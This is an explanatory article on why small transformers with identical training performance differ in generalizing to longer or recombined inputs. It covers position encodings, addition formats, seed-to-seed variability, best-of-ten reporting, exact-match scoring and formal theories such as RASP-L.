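# Why transformers that fit their training lengths equally well differ on longer and recombined inputs

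## What does it mean to fit the training lengths but fail on longer inputs?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Researchers also train much smaller ones from scratch on problems with exact answers, such as adding two numbers or copying a string, because they can control every training example and check every answer. Two small transformers with the same design and training examples, but different random starting values, may both learn to add numbers of up to 40 digits without error. One may then make mistakes at 60 digits, while the other still adds correctly at 100.

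### From tokens to an answer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which in arithmetic experiments are usually single digits and signs, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes each layer as having two parts. The first part contains several attention heads. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and scores how well it matches a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs a weighted average of information from those positions, so it moves information from one place in the sequence to another. The second part is a small network that processes each position separately.

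After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given "42+39=", it should put nearly all the probability on 8. The model then runs again with the 8 added to its input and produces 1, then runs once more and produces an end marker. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities, to make the correct next token more probable.

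A run is one complete training of a model. It starts from random weights and goes through the training examples in a random order. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, and some experimenters use separate seeds for the weights and the order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did this for a language model and found that the final loss (the error measure that training reduces) had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 across runs, whether they differed in either seed alone or both. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of a run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fifty language-model runs, has 154 checkpoints for each run.

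If the training sums have 1 to 40 digits, a 23-digit sum that wasn't in the training data is still in-distribution, because it comes from the same range and kind of inputs. A 41-digit sum is out-of-distribution. Length generalization means correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Compositional generalization means correct performance on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, in SCAN, a standard set of toy commands, the model must translate "jump twice and run left" into the matching list of actions, though the training data might have included "jump twice" and "run left" only separately.

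Most of the arithmetic experiments score by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. This is harsher on longer answers. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 100-digit answer right only about 37% of the time.

### How the model knows where a token stands

Attention alone depends little on token order, because a query matches a key equally well wherever the key is. A position encoding adds information about where each token is.

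Absolute encodings add to each token's vector another vector representing its position in the sequence. These position vectors are either computed from a fixed formula of sines and cosines or learned. Relative encodings act inside attention and depend on the distance between two tokens. Google's T5 model adds a learned number to each attention score based on this distance, using the same number for all distances past a threshold. ALiBi, another relative encoding, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

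*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) describes rotary encoding, or RoPE, as the industry standard for large language models. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The rotations of a query at position 30 and a key at position 27 differ by three steps, as do those at positions 530 and 527. The match between a query and a key therefore depends on their contents and the gap between their positions.

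A transformer can also work without a positional encoding, an option known as NoPE. In a model that predicts the next token, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first position therefore averages over one token and the tenth over ten, and this difference helps indicate where each token is. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a transformer without any encoding can recover absolute positions in its first layer and use relative ones in later layers.

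Two further methods aim directly at longer inputs. FIRE, which Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, introduced, is a relative encoding in which a small network learns what to add to each attention score. In its basic form, the network's input is the distance between the two tokens divided by the position of the later one. A token 30 places back from position 60 and a token 300 places back from position 600 both give 0.5, and the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence grows. (The full version takes logarithms first, and divides by a fixed learned length early in the sequence.)

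Randomized positions can be added to other encodings. The method draws random position numbers from a range much larger than the sequence length and assigns them to the tokens in increasing order, so five tokens might be numbered 3, 212, 640, 641 and 1,900 instead of 1 to 5. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained on sequences of at most 40 tokens but drew the numbers from 1 to 2,048, so no position number was new when they tested at lengths up to 500. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw from a continuous range instead of whole numbers.

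A longer input contains positions that may never have appeared in training, and these are as new to the model as a word it was never trained on. The problem is clearest with learned absolute encodings. If no training input has more than 40 tokens, the vector for position 41 never affects the loss, so the task never shapes it. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, proved that such a vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also trained a single attention head to copy the token just before the last one, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned absolute positions, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% on longer sequences, where guessing gives 5%. With RoPE, its accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

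Training on every position can be enough to fix this failure. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) packed several short examples into one long input and shifted them around at random. Their model, which used learned absolute positions and was trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers, then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that whether later positions occurred in training also explains some of the disagreement over which encoding is best, because absolute encodings look much worse in experiments that leave those positions untrained.

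Unfamiliar positions explain only part of the failure. Nevermann and Gros kept every input at 256 tokens, so no position was new, and varied only how far back the tokens to be copied were. Models trained on gaps of 15 to 25 tokens still lost accuracy outside that range, most with RoPE and least with no positional encoding. RoPE did well in the single-head experiment because the right token was always one place back, whatever the input length, whereas in addition problems that distance changes.

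### Adding 42 and 39

A model that writes the answer to 42 + 39, which is 81, from left to right has to begin with the 8. To get 8 rather than 7, it must already have worked out that 2 + 9 carries a one. Even in longer sums, the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000, but 380 + 619 is 999. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that a procedure that writes the most significant digit first needs access to all the digits of both numbers before it writes anything.

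If we write all the numbers backwards, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes 24 + 93 = 18. The first step is 2 + 9 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The second is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Each output digit depends on two digits and a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, however long the numbers are.

The model can recover the carry from the digits already in the sequence, so it does not have to store it. Suppose the previous pair of digits was 2 and 7, which add up to 9. If the answer digit for that pair is 9, no carry came in and none goes out. If it is 0, a carry came in and another goes out.

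Lee and colleagues reversed only the answer, so that the sum of 128 + 367 was written as 594. With ordinary answers, their small transformer levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy on three-digit sums, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, it learned to add perfectly from about 2,500. Reversal makes an easy procedure available, but it does not force the model to learn the digits in the reversed order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers adding four numbers mastered the most significant digit first and the least significant last, whichever order they wrote the digits in.

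The model must also find the two digits to add. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, regard this as the main obstacle to longer sums. In the fully reversed format, with *n* digits in each number and one token per symbol, the matching digit of the second number lies *n* tokens behind the token from which the model predicts, and that of the first number lies 2*n* + 1 tokens behind it. Both distances grow with *n*. An attention head that always looks back 40 tokens finds the right digit of the second number when the numbers have 40 digits, but finds the neighboring digit when they have 41. Zhou, Alon and colleagues saw this kind of error in models trained on up to 10 digits, which often added adjacent digits when given 11.

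Index hints remove the need to count. They give digits in the same place the same letter, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, or a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8 in reversed form. To fill in the digit after an "a" in the answer, the model needs only to find the earlier a's and retrieve the digits that follow them. Transformers readily learn attention heads that do this, known as induction heads. To keep long sums from running out of labels or using unfamiliar ones, Zhou, Alon and colleagues labeled each example with a random consecutive stretch of an ordered set of 102 labels. Different 40-digit training examples could then together cover all the labels that a 100-digit number needs.

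### Many functions, one training score

Suppose a model gets every sum of up to 40 digits right. It could have learned ordinary addition. It could also have learned a function that adds correctly up to 40 digits but ignores all carries in longer sums, or one that reads the neighboring digit instead of the correct one in longer sums. These functions give the same answers at the training lengths and differ only on longer sums, so neither training accuracy nor a test on fresh sums of the same lengths can show which one the model learned.

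More examples from the training range would not determine how a model handles longer inputs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained on 30 million sums, out of roughly 10^80 possible pairs of numbers with up to 40 digits. Even a model that added all 10^80 pairs correctly could still fail at 41 digits.

The trained model still produces an answer at 41 digits, because its weights determine an output for longer inputs too. If the training examples do not determine which answer it gives, that depends on the design of the network, the format of the data, the training procedure or the random choices of the run. Singh and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a solution that works at every length exists and whether training selects it. A shortcut is a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution but not in general, and the training score does not penalize a shortcut that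 fails only on longer inputs. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) therefore treats longer inputs as a sharp test of whether a model has learned an algorithm or a shortcut tied to particular lengths.

### When every run fails, and when only some do

On some tasks, no run extrapolates. The usual example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols, using ten seeds and three learning rates, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Even the best run with the best encoding scored only 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

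Changing the task's format can remove that failure. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also found no length generalization on plain parity, but when they had the model write out a running tally with index hints, most runs trained on long enough strings extrapolated perfectly to length 50.

On other tasks, some runs extrapolate and others do not. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models to add, using FIRE position encodings, randomized positions, reversed digits and index hints. The models saw the same sums in the same order but started from different initial weights. All ten were perfect within the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, with the best above 98% at 100 digits. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also kept the dataset fixed and found that only some initial weights led to success on longer sums. The successful runs show that the network can represent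 a procedure that works on longer inputs and that training can find it.

Published scores can hide how much training runs differ. An average of 50% at some length may come from ten runs that each get half the sums right, or from five that get every sum right and five that get none right. Reporting the best of ten runs, a common choice in this literature, shows that success is possible but not how often to expect it. Someone who trains a single model and sees it fail at 60 digits needs more runs to find out whether the task is out of reach in that format or the seed was unlucky.

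## How far apart are runs that look the same in training?

Zhou, Alon and colleagues varied only the initial weights across their ten addition models. Each model had about 25 million weights in six layers, with eight attention heads per layer. They trained each one for 50,000 steps on numbers of 1 to 40 digits, with every length equally common.

Nothing in the training record separated the runs. After 10,000 steps, a fifth of the way through, every model's training loss was close to zero, and all ten added perfectly at the trained lengths. At 100 digits, the best model got more than 98% of sums right and two got almost none right, with the other seven somewhere in between. Each score comes from 1,000 test sums, so luck in the choice of sums could shift it by only about three percentage points. (Scores on long sums also rose and fell between checkpoints of the same run.)

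Excluding the two near-zero runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers at 100 digits had just one wrong digit. A model that fails 40% of 100-digit sums in this way still gets more than 99% of the digits right. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one, so carrying was not the main difficulty. Errors were also not concentrated at one position in the answer, except in a few individual checkpoints. Models with other position encodings made more basic errors, often misidentifying where the addition began or ended and stopping too early.

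### Initial weights and data order

Zhou, Alon and colleagues then trained fifteen models, combining three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. Models that started from the same weights and saw the same sums in a different order could still perform very differently on long sums. A difference in either the initial weights or the data order is therefore enough to make two runs perform differently.

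Some initial weights did well almost regardless of the data order. Zhou, Alon and colleagues compare them to winning lottery tickets, a reference to the hypothesis that a large network contains from the start a small part that would learn just as well by itself. If some initial weights are reliably better, researchers could save and reuse them.

Three sets of initial weights are too few to settle this, though. If the initial weights had no such influence and every run had a 70% chance of doing well, at least one of the three sets would still do well under all five data orders 42% of the time. With a 50% chance per run, this would happen only 9% of the time. A second grid, with two sets of weights and five data orders, is also too small to settle the matter.

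### What the best of ten runs shows

The headline result, 98% accuracy at 2.5 times the longest training length, comes from the best of ten runs. It shows that the recipe can work, but a recipe that rarely works could also produce one such run.

If one run in five succeeds, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

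| Share of runs that succeed | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Someone who can do only one run would much prefer a method that works half the time to one that works a fifth of the time, but the best of ten runs will usually look equally good for both. Even a method that works once in 200 runs has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

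Ten failed runs also can't show that a method never works. In the same study, even the best of ten runs got visibly worse past 60 digits with RoPE, with KerpleLog (another encoding based on distance) and with no position encoding. Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed encoding such as FIRE is essential. But a method that works one time in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, and ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The three alternatives to FIRE probably succeed less often than that in this recipe.

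The number of runs matters even when they differ by degree rather than simply succeeding or failing. If accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average run would score 50%, while the best of five would average 83% and the best of ten 91%. A fair comparison of methods therefore needs the same number of runs for each. Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared their recipe with four earlier ones, but they did ten runs of only one of these, the recipe of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, and took the figures for the other three from the original papers.

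Comparing best runs can also favor the more erratic method, because a wider spread of scores tends to produce a higher maximum. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained hybrids of attention and a recurrent network, which updates a stored state as it reads each token. The task was to keep a running total modulo 5, with training sequences of up to 40 numbers. At length 80, seven runs of the basic design averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 points, while seven runs of a modified design averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 8. The averages are nearly equal, and the modified design is the better choice for anyone planning a single run, but a comparison of best runs would tend to favor the basic design.

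Some papers report both the best result from any seed and the average across seeds. The main table in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives the greatest length any seed reached, and an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. One appendix entry is 500 ± 436. Three runs that reached lengths of 200, 300 and 1,000 would produce those figures, and the main table would then show 1,000.

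For some purposes, it makes sense to report the best run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tests theories about which tasks a transformer can solve at every length. Such theories often address only whether suitable weights exist, so a single success counts against a prediction that they don't. Altabaa and colleagues trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and counted a task as solved if any one model stayed above 90% (on a scale where guessing scores 0) at every tested size up to 256. They trained 135 models per task, using five seeds for each combination of three model sizes and nine position encodings.

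One of the tasks was to track matching brackets nested to any depth. Only one of the 135 models succeeded, one seed of a medium-sized model with no position encoding. Another task, which a simple induction head can do, was to name the symbol that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Models succeeded at it in five of the 27 combinations of size and encoding. Both tasks count as solved. If every run had only a 1% chance of success, there would still be a 74% chance of at least one success in 135 runs. The real runs differed in design, so their chances were surely unequal. The grade is therefore good evidence that training can produce a model that solves the task, but poor evidence of how often it does.

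Another option is to average over runs. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer transformers with 20 seeds per task on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them on strings about ten times as long. They chose a checkpoint from each run by its accuracy at the longest training length. Choosing by accuracy on longer inputs would have been another way of picking the best of many tries. On the longer strings, the models averaged 100% accuracy when the task was to output the first symbol and about 60% when it was to output the symbol at a given position, where guessing gives 50%.

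An average score of 60% over twenty runs could come from twenty runs that each score near 60%, or from four perfect runs and sixteen at chance (50%). To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the individual scores, or at least a histogram.

Zhu and Chiang also calculated what fraction of all weight settings within a bounded range gives the right answer on every input of length *n*. For the first-symbol task, this fraction levels off at a constant as *n* grows. For the lookup task, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^3, so making inputs ten times as long reduces it to about a thousandth of its value. These fractions aren't success rates, because training does not pick weights evenly at random. But they do show how a task can be solvable at each length while the solutions become harder to find as length grows.

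### Hundreds of runs per model size

Ten runs are enough to show that results vary, but not how they are distributed. If the true success rate is 20%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 200 runs, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained on that larger scale in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to explain emergence, the seemingly sudden appearance of some abilities as language models get bigger. Papers on emergence usually plot one run per model size, or the average of a few. Zhao and colleagues suspected that some of the sudden jumps came from seeds that happened to succeed at one size and fail at the next.

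They used two tasks, addition and counting. For addition, which used reversed answers and index hints, they trained 200 seeds at each model size on numbers of 1 to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. This is a much smaller increase in length than from 40 to 100, and their models used RoPE instead of FIRE. For counting, the model was given a start and an end, such as 5 and 9, and had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained 250 seeds at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

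They varied model size by changing either the number of attention heads per layer or the number of layers. For addition, they trained six-layer models with 1 to 12 heads per layer, and eight-head models with 1 to 12 layers. For counting, they trained four-layer models with 1 to 16 heads per layer, and eight-head models with 1 to 8 layers. They trained every model until it converged on the training lengths.

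#### Two clusters and a minimum size

At many of these sizes, the accuracies on longer addition problems were bimodal, forming one low cluster and one high cluster. The models in each histogram had the same design and the same kind of training data, and differed only in seed.

The smallest addition models all failed at 40 digits. The high cluster appeared abruptly when the eight-head models reached three layers or the six-layer models reached two heads per layer, rather than growing gradually out of the low one. Zhao and colleagues quantified this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one histogram must be shifted and reshaped to match another. The distance to the largest models' histogram dropped sharply at these two points.

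They take these points to mark the minimum capacity for the task, below which a model cannot learn a general procedure with any seed and above which it may or may not. The depth boundary is a little uncertain because an appendix lists two-layer models among the most clearly bimodal. Even with 200 failures in 200 runs, the true success rate could be up to about 1.5%.

One-layer models counted almost perfectly through 30 numbers, but all failed at 60, and making them wider did not help. Their performance at the training lengths did not reveal this failure.

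#### Mean, most common score and share of successes

Once the high cluster exists, the mode (the most common score) can jump from low to high at some model size, while the mean rises more smoothly as models grow. The share of successful addition runs, which Zhao and colleagues defined as those with more than 20% accuracy at 40 digits, also rises more smoothly than the mode, as does the average score of those runs. The main exception is the step from two to three layers, where the high cluster first appears.

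Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% because most runs now succeed. Someone who trained one model of each size would most likely see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. They might conclude that the larger model had crossed a threshold, even though 40% of the smaller models could already do the task.

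On the counting task, one seed's curve rose almost in a straight line. Another's stayed low, then jumped between two neighboring model sizes, where its models went from the low cluster to the high one. Using the same seed at every size does not remove this luck, because the seed generates different initial weights in networks of different sizes, with no meaningful relation between them. If half the runs succeed at each of two sizes, comparing one run from each will show a jump a quarter of the time and a fall just as often, even though size made no difference.

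The mean can also mislead, because it combines how often runs succeed with how well the successful runs do. For four-layer counting models, average accuracy at 60 numbers first fell and then recovered as the models got wider. The share of runs that succeeded, here those scoring above 50%, also fell and recovered, but the average score of those successful runs kept improving.

At the largest model sizes, the low cluster disappeared for counting but not for addition. Some of these models still failed to add numbers only five digits longer than any they had trained on.

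### Does exact match create the gap?

All these accuracies are exact-match scores, and an all-or-nothing scoring rule can turn small differences into large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued for this reason that many sudden improvements in language models come from the scoring rule, a well-known objection that Zhao and colleagues answer directly.

A model that gets 1% of digits wrong, with independent errors, gets only about 37% of 100-digit answers right. A model that gets 0.1% of digits wrong gets about 90% right (0.999^100). The two models may follow the same procedure, with one slightly less reliable at each step.

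Scoring an answer as correct only when every digit is right could even produce two clusters of scores from models that don't fall into two groups. On 40-digit answers, a model scores above 90% if its digit error rate is below about 0.26%, and below 10% if it is above about 5.6%. If a large set of models had error rates spread evenly on a log scale from 0.01% to 50%, about 38% of them would score above 90%, about 26% would score below 10%, and only 36% would fall in between. A histogram of their scores would have a peak at each end.

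Some of the spread among the ten addition runs fits this description. If errors are independent, a model that scores 98% at 100 digits gets about 0.02% of digits wrong, and one that scores 50% gets about 0.7% wrong. Both rates are small, and the errors in eight of the runs were mostly single-digit, which suggests that those models differed mainly in reliability. Still, the second rate is more than thirty times the first, which is a large difference when the sums need to be correct.

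The objection is weaker for runs that fail almost completely, because the models were also scored by exact match within the training range. A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 sums of 40 digits very probably gets fewer than 0.3% of such sums wrong, and so fewer than about 0.0075% of digits. At that error rate per digit, it would get over 99% of 100-digit sums right. To score below 1%, it must get more than 4% of digits wrong, several hundred times the earlier rate. The same goes for the one-layer counting models. If their error rate per number had stayed the same, going from 30 numbers to 60 would only have squared their accuracy, turning 99% into 98%. So error rates rose on longer inputs, and they rose much more in some addition runs than in others.

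That leaves the question of whether the runs form two groups or a continuum that exact match has pulled apart. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a measure that has no cutoff. They gave the model each test problem along with the correct answer up to some token, and recorded its loss on the next correct token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token, so it is 0.01 if the probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. They took the largest loss anywhere in the answer and averaged this over all the test problems:

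error(*f*, *X*) = (1/|*X*|) Σ max_*i* *L*(*f*(*x*_0, …, *x*_(*i*−1)), *x*_*i*)

Here *f* is the model, *X* is the set of test problems, and *L* is the loss on one token. The sum is over the problems *x* in *X*, and the maximum is over the tokens of each problem. A small change in the token losses changes this measure only slightly, but it can flip exact match from right to wrong. Taking the maximum keeps one badly predicted digit from being hidden in an average with 39 good ones. The model always continues from the correct answer, so an early mistake doesn't affect the losses on later tokens.

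The clusters remained, and for addition they were clearest at about the same model sizes as under exact match. Zhao and colleagues also measured the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token, averaged over problems, and again found two clusters. The clusters were less distinct for counting. In two-layer models, about a quarter of the runs failed, and these failures formed a wide, low bump above a long tail instead of a sharp second peak.

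This is good evidence against the claim that the cutoff alone produces the clusters, but the scoring rule could still have some effect. The largest loss, like exact match, depends on the worst digit, so one poorly predicted digit can outweigh an otherwise excellent answer. Whether a histogram has one peak or two also depends partly on its scale, since even a smooth change of scale can spread a cluster out or squeeze scattered points together. The average error rate per digit might separate the runs less clearly, but someone who needs a correct sum needs every digit to be right.

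### Other tasks and larger models

*Extrapolation by Association* helps separate the effect of seeds from that of unfamiliar positions. Its models learned reversed addition on numbers of up to 16 digits, and related tasks, such as addition without carries, on inputs of up to 32. Each group of tasks had five seeds, all trained on the same data. Accuracy up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable. From 17 to 32 digits it varied strongly, and beyond 32 it stayed low for every seed.

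The models had therefore trained on lengths of 17 to 32, but only in the easier tasks. Although the positions were no longer new, what the models learned from those tasks transferred to full addition with some seeds and not with others. Random starting weights therefore matter even when training has covered the test lengths in another form, though five seeds are too few to show whether the results form two clusters.

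Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed up the work of Zhao and colleagues with Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model received a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence, and had to supply the next number. This measures how often models that differ only in seed acquire the same skill, though it doesn't test inputs longer than those in training.

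Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million weights. The successful seeds learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as successful if its most probable next token was correct, which is again an all-or-nothing rule. They also tracked the probability of the correct number during training. In the run they plotted, this probability stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The scoring rule can't have caused this jump, because a probability has no cutoff.

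All ten runs succeeded at each of the two larger sizes, which is encouraging, but ten runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. If each run had a 20% chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 11% of the time.

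## Why do short examples leave the algorithm open?

Many algorithms make no mistakes on short inputs, so a model's behavior on longer ones depends on which of these algorithms a transformer can carry out, and which of those training tends to find. Researchers know much more about what transformers can compute than about what they learn to compute.

### Programs that work at every length

A model that has to count from 5 to 9 can find the start marker, read the two numbers after it, and look at the last number it wrote. If that number is 9, it stops. Otherwise, it adds one and writes the result. This procedure doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, so weights that carry it out for 20 numbers also work for 200. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found some evidence that their trained counting models work this way.

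They wrote such procedures in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A line of RASP either changes each token separately or gathers information from other positions, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can take only a fixed number of steps before each token it writes. RASP-L also limits what a program can do with positions: it can check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next one, but it can't halve a position to find the middle of the input. Position encodings that support such arithmetic on 20 tokens probably won't support it on 50.

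The RASP-L conjecture states that a transformer that has fully learned its training task is likely to succeed on longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

The idea behind the conjecture is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the examples.

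Short examples most easily violate the diversity condition. When every training sequence had the same length, the counting models did not generalize at all. Ordinary addition, with the most significant digit first, is a subtler case. A carry only passes through a pair of digits that add up to 9, and just 10% of random pairs do, so a model that looked only three digits to the right would have enough information about 99.9% of the time. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models on random sums with index hints, and the models failed on longer sums with the longest possible carries. When the training sums contained carries of all lengths in equal proportion, models succeeded on the longer sums.

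The conjecture fits the study's seven main tasks. Transformers generalized on the four with simple RASP-L programs but not on the other three. But the conjecture is hard to refute, because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program that fits a training set, and failing to think of a simple program doesn't prove that none exists.

### Copying with and without repeated symbols

Suppose a model is copying "a c d b" and has written "a c" so far. An induction head finds the earlier c and copies the token after it, d. This works for a string of any length, as long as no symbol occurs twice. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models on strings without repeats of up to 40 tokens, and the models copied strings of 50 tokens perfectly.

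With only two symbols, the lookup is ambiguous. A model that is copying "a b a a b" and has just written the first a finds three a's in the original, followed by b, a and b. To choose correctly, it has to track how many symbols it has copied and go to the matching place in the original, which takes position arithmetic that RASP-L doesn't allow. Models trained on these strings failed at longer lengths.

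Matching the last ten symbols instead of just the last one is a shortcut that works on short strings. A random binary string of length 20 has at most about a 3% chance of containing the same ten-symbol stretch twice. A random string of length 200 contains about 18 such repeated pairs on average, and many of them leave the head with two conflicting symbols to copy. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* cites consistent experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, in which transformers could copy longer strings if the strings contained no repeated stretches.

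The model must also learn when to stop, and training can teach it which symbol comes next without teaching it how long an answer can be. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained very small transformers to copy strings of 31 to 40 symbols, drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Error rates rose to nearly 100% as soon as the strings were longer than 40 symbols, but most of the wrong answers copied the string correctly until they ended too early. In another version of the task, the models had to pad every answer to 70 tokens, so training covered the later positions too. These models switched to padding too early.

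### Parity

A person can find the parity of a string by starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This takes one step per symbol, whereas a transformer that answers immediately has only one step per layer. The transformer could instead count all the 1s in parallel and then work out whether the total is even. But if an attention head averages over *n* tokens, changing one bit moves the average by only 1/*n*, so later layers have to detect a difference of 0.025 at 40 tokens and 0.0025 at 400.

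*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) found that even large pretrained models failed on longer versions of simple reasoning tasks after further training. Prompting the models with a few solved examples, with the intermediate steps written out, helped. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got a similar benefit in small models with their running tally. They trained 20 models for each maximum training length. Some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols were perfect at length 50, as were all of those trained on strings of up to 40.

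Without the tally, a model may fail to fit even its training examples. Altabaa and colleagues trained five models on 65,536 examples of eight-bit parity. There are only 256 different strings of eight bits, yet the models got just 50% to 59% right on a sample of their own training data. They failed because they had found no algorithm that fit the examples, not because they had picked the wrong one from several that did.

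Altabaa and colleagues favor an explanation by Hahn and Rofin (2024) based on parity's sensitivity to its input. Flipping any input bit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing such a function must be similarly sensitive to its weights, so good solutions lie in narrow, isolated regions of weight space that training has trouble reaching.

### When do the wrong algorithms drop out?

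*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves part of the RASP-L conjecture for an idealized learner rather than for real training. For each length *n*, the learner is given the correct output for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. Among the transformers that reproduce all those outputs, it picks one that is as simple as possible, or nearly so. Simpler transformers have fewer layers and heads, lower numerical precision, smaller weights and less position-based attention between distant tokens.

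The theorem concerns tasks that a "limit transformer" can do. A limit transformer is a mathematical idealization with limited precision and no maximum input length. Its position vectors must repeat after a fixed number of tokens, and any other effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between tokens and apply only to nearby ones. The theorem guarantees that for these tasks, once the training inputs are long enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to twice the training length. Conversely, if the learner reliably succeeds in this way without needing ever more complex transformers, a limit transformer can do the task.

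The proof works by elimination. Some algorithm of fixed complexity is correct at every length, so the learner never needs to pick one that is much more complex. There are only finitely many different algorithms up to that complexity, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough that every wrong algorithm makes a mistake on them, only correct ones remain. With shorter inputs, at least one wrong algorithm still fits all the examples, so the learner may pick it.

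To work out which tasks qualify, the paper uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier positions that have some property, then add, subtract and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both, but none can compute parity. Even limit transformers can't copy arbitrary strings or add *n*-digit numbers. If we cut an input in half, all the information a limit transformer needs from the first half must fit into a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the length, whereas copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them.

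These results predicted well which languages transformers would succeed on in experiments. The paper examines 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Thirteen of them have a C-RASP program, and the paper proves that the other four do not. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded at lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the four. However, the experimenters tried training settings until they found one that did well at lengths up to 100, so the experiments show that some setting works for each of the 13 languages, but not how often a run would succeed.

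Real training also differs from the idealized learner because it uses a sample of inputs instead of all of them and may not find the simplest solution. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that the guarantees for C\*-RASP, a later extension of C-RASP, assume the same kind of idealized learner.

### How long do training inputs have to be?

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but does not specify it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds on that length, for limit transformers with one or two layers.

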